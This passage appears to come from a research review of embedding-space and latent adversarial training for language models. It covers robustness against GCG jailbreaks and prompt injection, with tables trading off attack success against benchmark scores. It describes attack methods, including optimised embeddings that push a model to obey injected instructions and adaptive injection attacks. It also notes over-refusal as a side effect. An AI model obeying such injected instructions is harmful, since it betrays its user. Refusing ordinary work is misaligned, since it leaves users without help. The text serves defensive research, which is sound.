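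In their appendix, the most robust model across the radii had a GCG loss of 14.9 and an MMLU score of 0%, and the least robust had a loss near 0 and a score of about 39%. Changing β had a smaller effect. The smallest β gave a loss of 6.1 and a score of 25%, and the largest gave a loss of 0.8 and a score of 38%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gives about 25%, and a model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving valid answers.

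Xhonneux and colleagues report opposite effects of radius on MMLU in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, larger radii raised robustness and lowered MMLU, but in the appendix, MMLU rose from 0% to 39% as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text is almost certainly right. The original Gemma scores 38.9%, and training it without an attack changed the score by only 0.1 points, so a tiny radius should leave MMLU near 39%. The appendix's range of radii is also doubtful, since the Gemma model in the main results was trained with a radius of 0.1 and scored 37.5%. MMLU probably fell to 0% at a larger radius, closer to 0.3.

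Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained versions of GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens of web text. Each version was trained with a ten-step attack on the embeddings that raised the loss on the next token. The attack radius was 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 of the average embedding length, and the attacked text had a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 in the total loss.

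The table shows how much a ten-step attack raised each model's loss, so lower values mean a more robust model. The greater-than score is the probability the model puts on later years minus the probability it puts on the rest when completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17…". The last column is the share of the ten-step attack's damage that a single step achieved, assuming the single step did less damage.

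| Radius | Weight | Loss increase under attack | Greater-than score | Damage from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.642 | 0.671 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.609 | 77% |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.584 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.554 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.559 | 82% |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.500 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.442 | 89% |

At both weights, each increase in radius made the model more robust but worse at the year task. The year score also fell more for each further gain in robustness, as happens with images. The weakest setting removed 60% of the attack's damage and lowered the year score by 0.06. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 at a radius of 0.1 removed another 8% of the original damage and lowered the score by 0.11.

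Radius and weight were partly interchangeable. A radius of 0.1 with a weight of 0.2 gave almost the same two results as a radius of 0.05 with a weight of 0.5. The loss in capability also depended on the task. On a task that is much easier for GPT-2, choosing the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another, all the models were correct at least 99.4% of the time.

Unlike a jailbreak, Elimadi's attack raises the loss on ordinary text instead of seeking a harmful reply. The experiment also has no discrete attacks, so it shows how the radius affects robustness only in the embedding space.

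### One attack step or ten

One step of length ε during training protected Gemma from GCG about as well as ten smaller steps. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the two versions of CAPO with the original model, and the table gives the changes in percentage points. ARC consists of school science questions, in an easy and a harder set.

| Training attack | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, harder | GCG success |
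|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |
| One step | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −62.5 |

GCG succeeded on seven of 40 requests after ten-step training and on three of 40 after one-step training. This difference is too small to show that one step is better. One-step training also reduced utility slightly more, which fits the idea that a single step of length ε moves every embedding to the edge of its ball, while ten small steps may leave some inside it.

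Image models trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose all robustness to multi-step attacks. The Gemma experiment can't rule this out, because Xhonneux and colleagues tested one-step training on only one model, at one radius, and only against GCG. A ten-step embedding attack would test for it directly, because it searches the same ball as the training attack.

The last column of the GPT-2 table is somewhat reassuring. On the ordinary model, one step caused less than half the damage of ten, so the loss was far from linear inside the ball. On the adversarially trained models, it caused 77% to 89%. Elimadi disqualified two of the six adversarially trained models, both with the lower weight of 0.2, because their one-step and ten-step losses differed by more than 0.10, a possible sign of gradient masking. However, all six models trained with ten steps, and in experiments on images, a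 network can be close to linear after multi-step training and still collapse when trained with one step.

### A theory of the transfer

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on text. They start from the linear transformer that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length. This model solves a regression problem from N worked examples. They add a matrix W that converts each input into an embedding.

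1. During training, the attack moves the embedding of each example by at most ε.
2. During testing, the attack can't touch the embeddings. It moves the last M inputs by at most ρ each, which stands in for a text suffix.
3. As in the earlier proof, the model minimises an upper bound on the training loss.

For the resulting model, they proved that

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

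The σ values are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so the bound falls as ε grows. If all singular values equal s, the fraction depends on ε only through ε/s. This supports setting the radius relative to the size of the embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues did.

But the bound can fall even if the model becomes useless. Its final O(1) term doesn't shrink with the radius. In the proof, this constant is the average squared answer, which is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero, because Fu and Wang define error as half the squared difference. The bound therefore can't be used to tell a well-trained model from one that ignores its input.

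Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model suggests that large radii push it towards predicting zero. In the simplest case, with one-number inputs of variance 1, an embedding matrix equal to 1 and many examples, the model predicts the correct answer divided by 1 + ε², where ε is the radius. At ε = 1 it predicts half the correct answer, and at ε = 3 a tenth. A model that always predicts zero resists every attack, much as a chatbot that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. They give no bound on the error without an attack, so their theory covers robustness but not clean accuracy.

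The theorem also treats W as given, although a larger training radius could change W. The experiments on real chatbots confirm that CAT works, but they used only one radius, so they don't test whether robustness rises with ε.

The bound also suggests that a good embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and called the method ER-CAT. On Vicuna-7B, the win rate against Davinci003 rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, and GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. The penalty may not be the cause, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on either measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

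### Hidden layers and harder examples

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network instead of the token embeddings. Stephen Casper and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2024, with an attack that raises the ordinary training loss without aiming for a particular reply. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, it sometimes helped models forget triggers planted by poisoned training data. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues later used it against harmful behaviour in chatbots. Zhang and colleagues note that the method needs no explicit prompts that make the model fail.

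When an attack perturbs hidden layers, a radius that suits one layer may be too large or too small for another, because activations can have a different scale at each layer. Each attack step can also take less compute, because an attack on layer 16 of a 32-layer model, for example, only has to rerun the second half of the network. But a perturbed hidden activation is even further removed from real text than a perturbed embedding, because it needn't match any possible prompt.

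Training can also get more robustness from the same radius and steps by concentrating on the hardest examples. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, keeps the attack of CAT or CAPO and changes only how training averages the losses. It weights each example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and τ is a temperature that the method adjusts during training. Two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 45% and 55% when τ = 10, and 12% and 88% when τ = 1. WARDEN's ε limits how far the weights can move from equal and is unrelated to the perturbation.

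On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to about 5.7% with CAT. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, one version lowered the rate from 6.25% to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of harmless commands. The other version, which recalculates the temperature at each update, lowered the rate only to 4.5% but kept utility close to CAT's. Too much reweighting thus leads to over-refusal, as a larger radius does.

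### Embedding attacks against prompt injection

Continuous training did much worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried it on Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted ten embeddings into the injected text, initialised to those of common words such as "the" and "and", and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. They then trained the model to follow the user's request instead, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method related to IPO.

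They tried three positions for the extra embeddings and compared the results with training on fixed text injections. They tested on 9,160 examples and counted an attack as successful if any of six standard injections worked. All figures are percentages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Steps | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Injection success |
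|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.5 | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| Fixed text injections | – | 46.7 | 84.4 | 1.8 |
| Embeddings at random gaps | 5 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 7.0 |
| Embeddings at random gaps | 10 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 4.4 |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 3.3 |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 2.2 |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 4.4 |
| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 2.2 |

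Increasing the attack steps from five to ten made the model more robust at every position but lowered both benchmark scores. The trade-off was worst at the position between sentences, where the attack success rate fell by 1.1 points and the MMLU-Pro score by 19.3. Fixed text injections gave the lowest attack success rate, with no loss on either benchmark.

The different outcome has several possible causes. One is that Chen and colleagues describe no limit on how far the extra embeddings could move, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues limited each embedding's movement to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length in most runs. Chen and colleagues' optimiser, AdamW, usually changes each number by about the same small amount at every step, so doubling the steps roughly doubles the possible distance. Comparing five steps with ten therefore also compares a smaller radius with a larger one, as it did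 for FreeLB++ on BERT.

The training loss differed too. CAT mixes in harmless conversations, and CAPO compares the model with its original version's behaviour without an attack. In Chen and colleagues' DPO trials, the comparison model saw the injected text, which made it a poor guide to safe behaviour. Their main contribution, the SecPO loss, gives the comparison model the clean input instead. In their experiments with text attacks found by search, switching from DPO to SecPO lowered the success rate of one strong adaptive attack from 29.2% to 12.3%. They trained with the embedding attack only under DPO, so that training might work better with SecPO.

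Prompt injection may also be harder to defend against with this kind of training than jailbreaks are. A chatbot can resist a jailbreak by giving the same refusal to every harmful request, and small changes to the embeddings rarely disguise the topic. Against an injection, the model still has to do the user's task, and the right answer is different each time. It has to learn which instructions to trust, and training on small changes to the embeddings may teach it little about that.

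The test favoured the fixed text injections, which resemble the attacks used to train the model that did best. Chen and colleagues also attacked that model with adaptive methods, which adjust to its replies, and succeeded 84.6% to 95.1% of the time. They report no such test for the models trained on embeddings, so the ranking could change under stronger attacks.

Chen and colleagues instead trained against text injections that a second language model wrote and improved over 30 rounds, with 240 attempts per example. Together with the SecPO loss, this lowered the average success rate of three adaptive attacks from 89.6% to 10.5%, while average scores on six benchmarks stayed about the same. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. They then reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times as large, in seven hours on eight GPUs. The same three attacks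 had an average success rate of 9.2% against this model, so training on injections found against one model also protected another.
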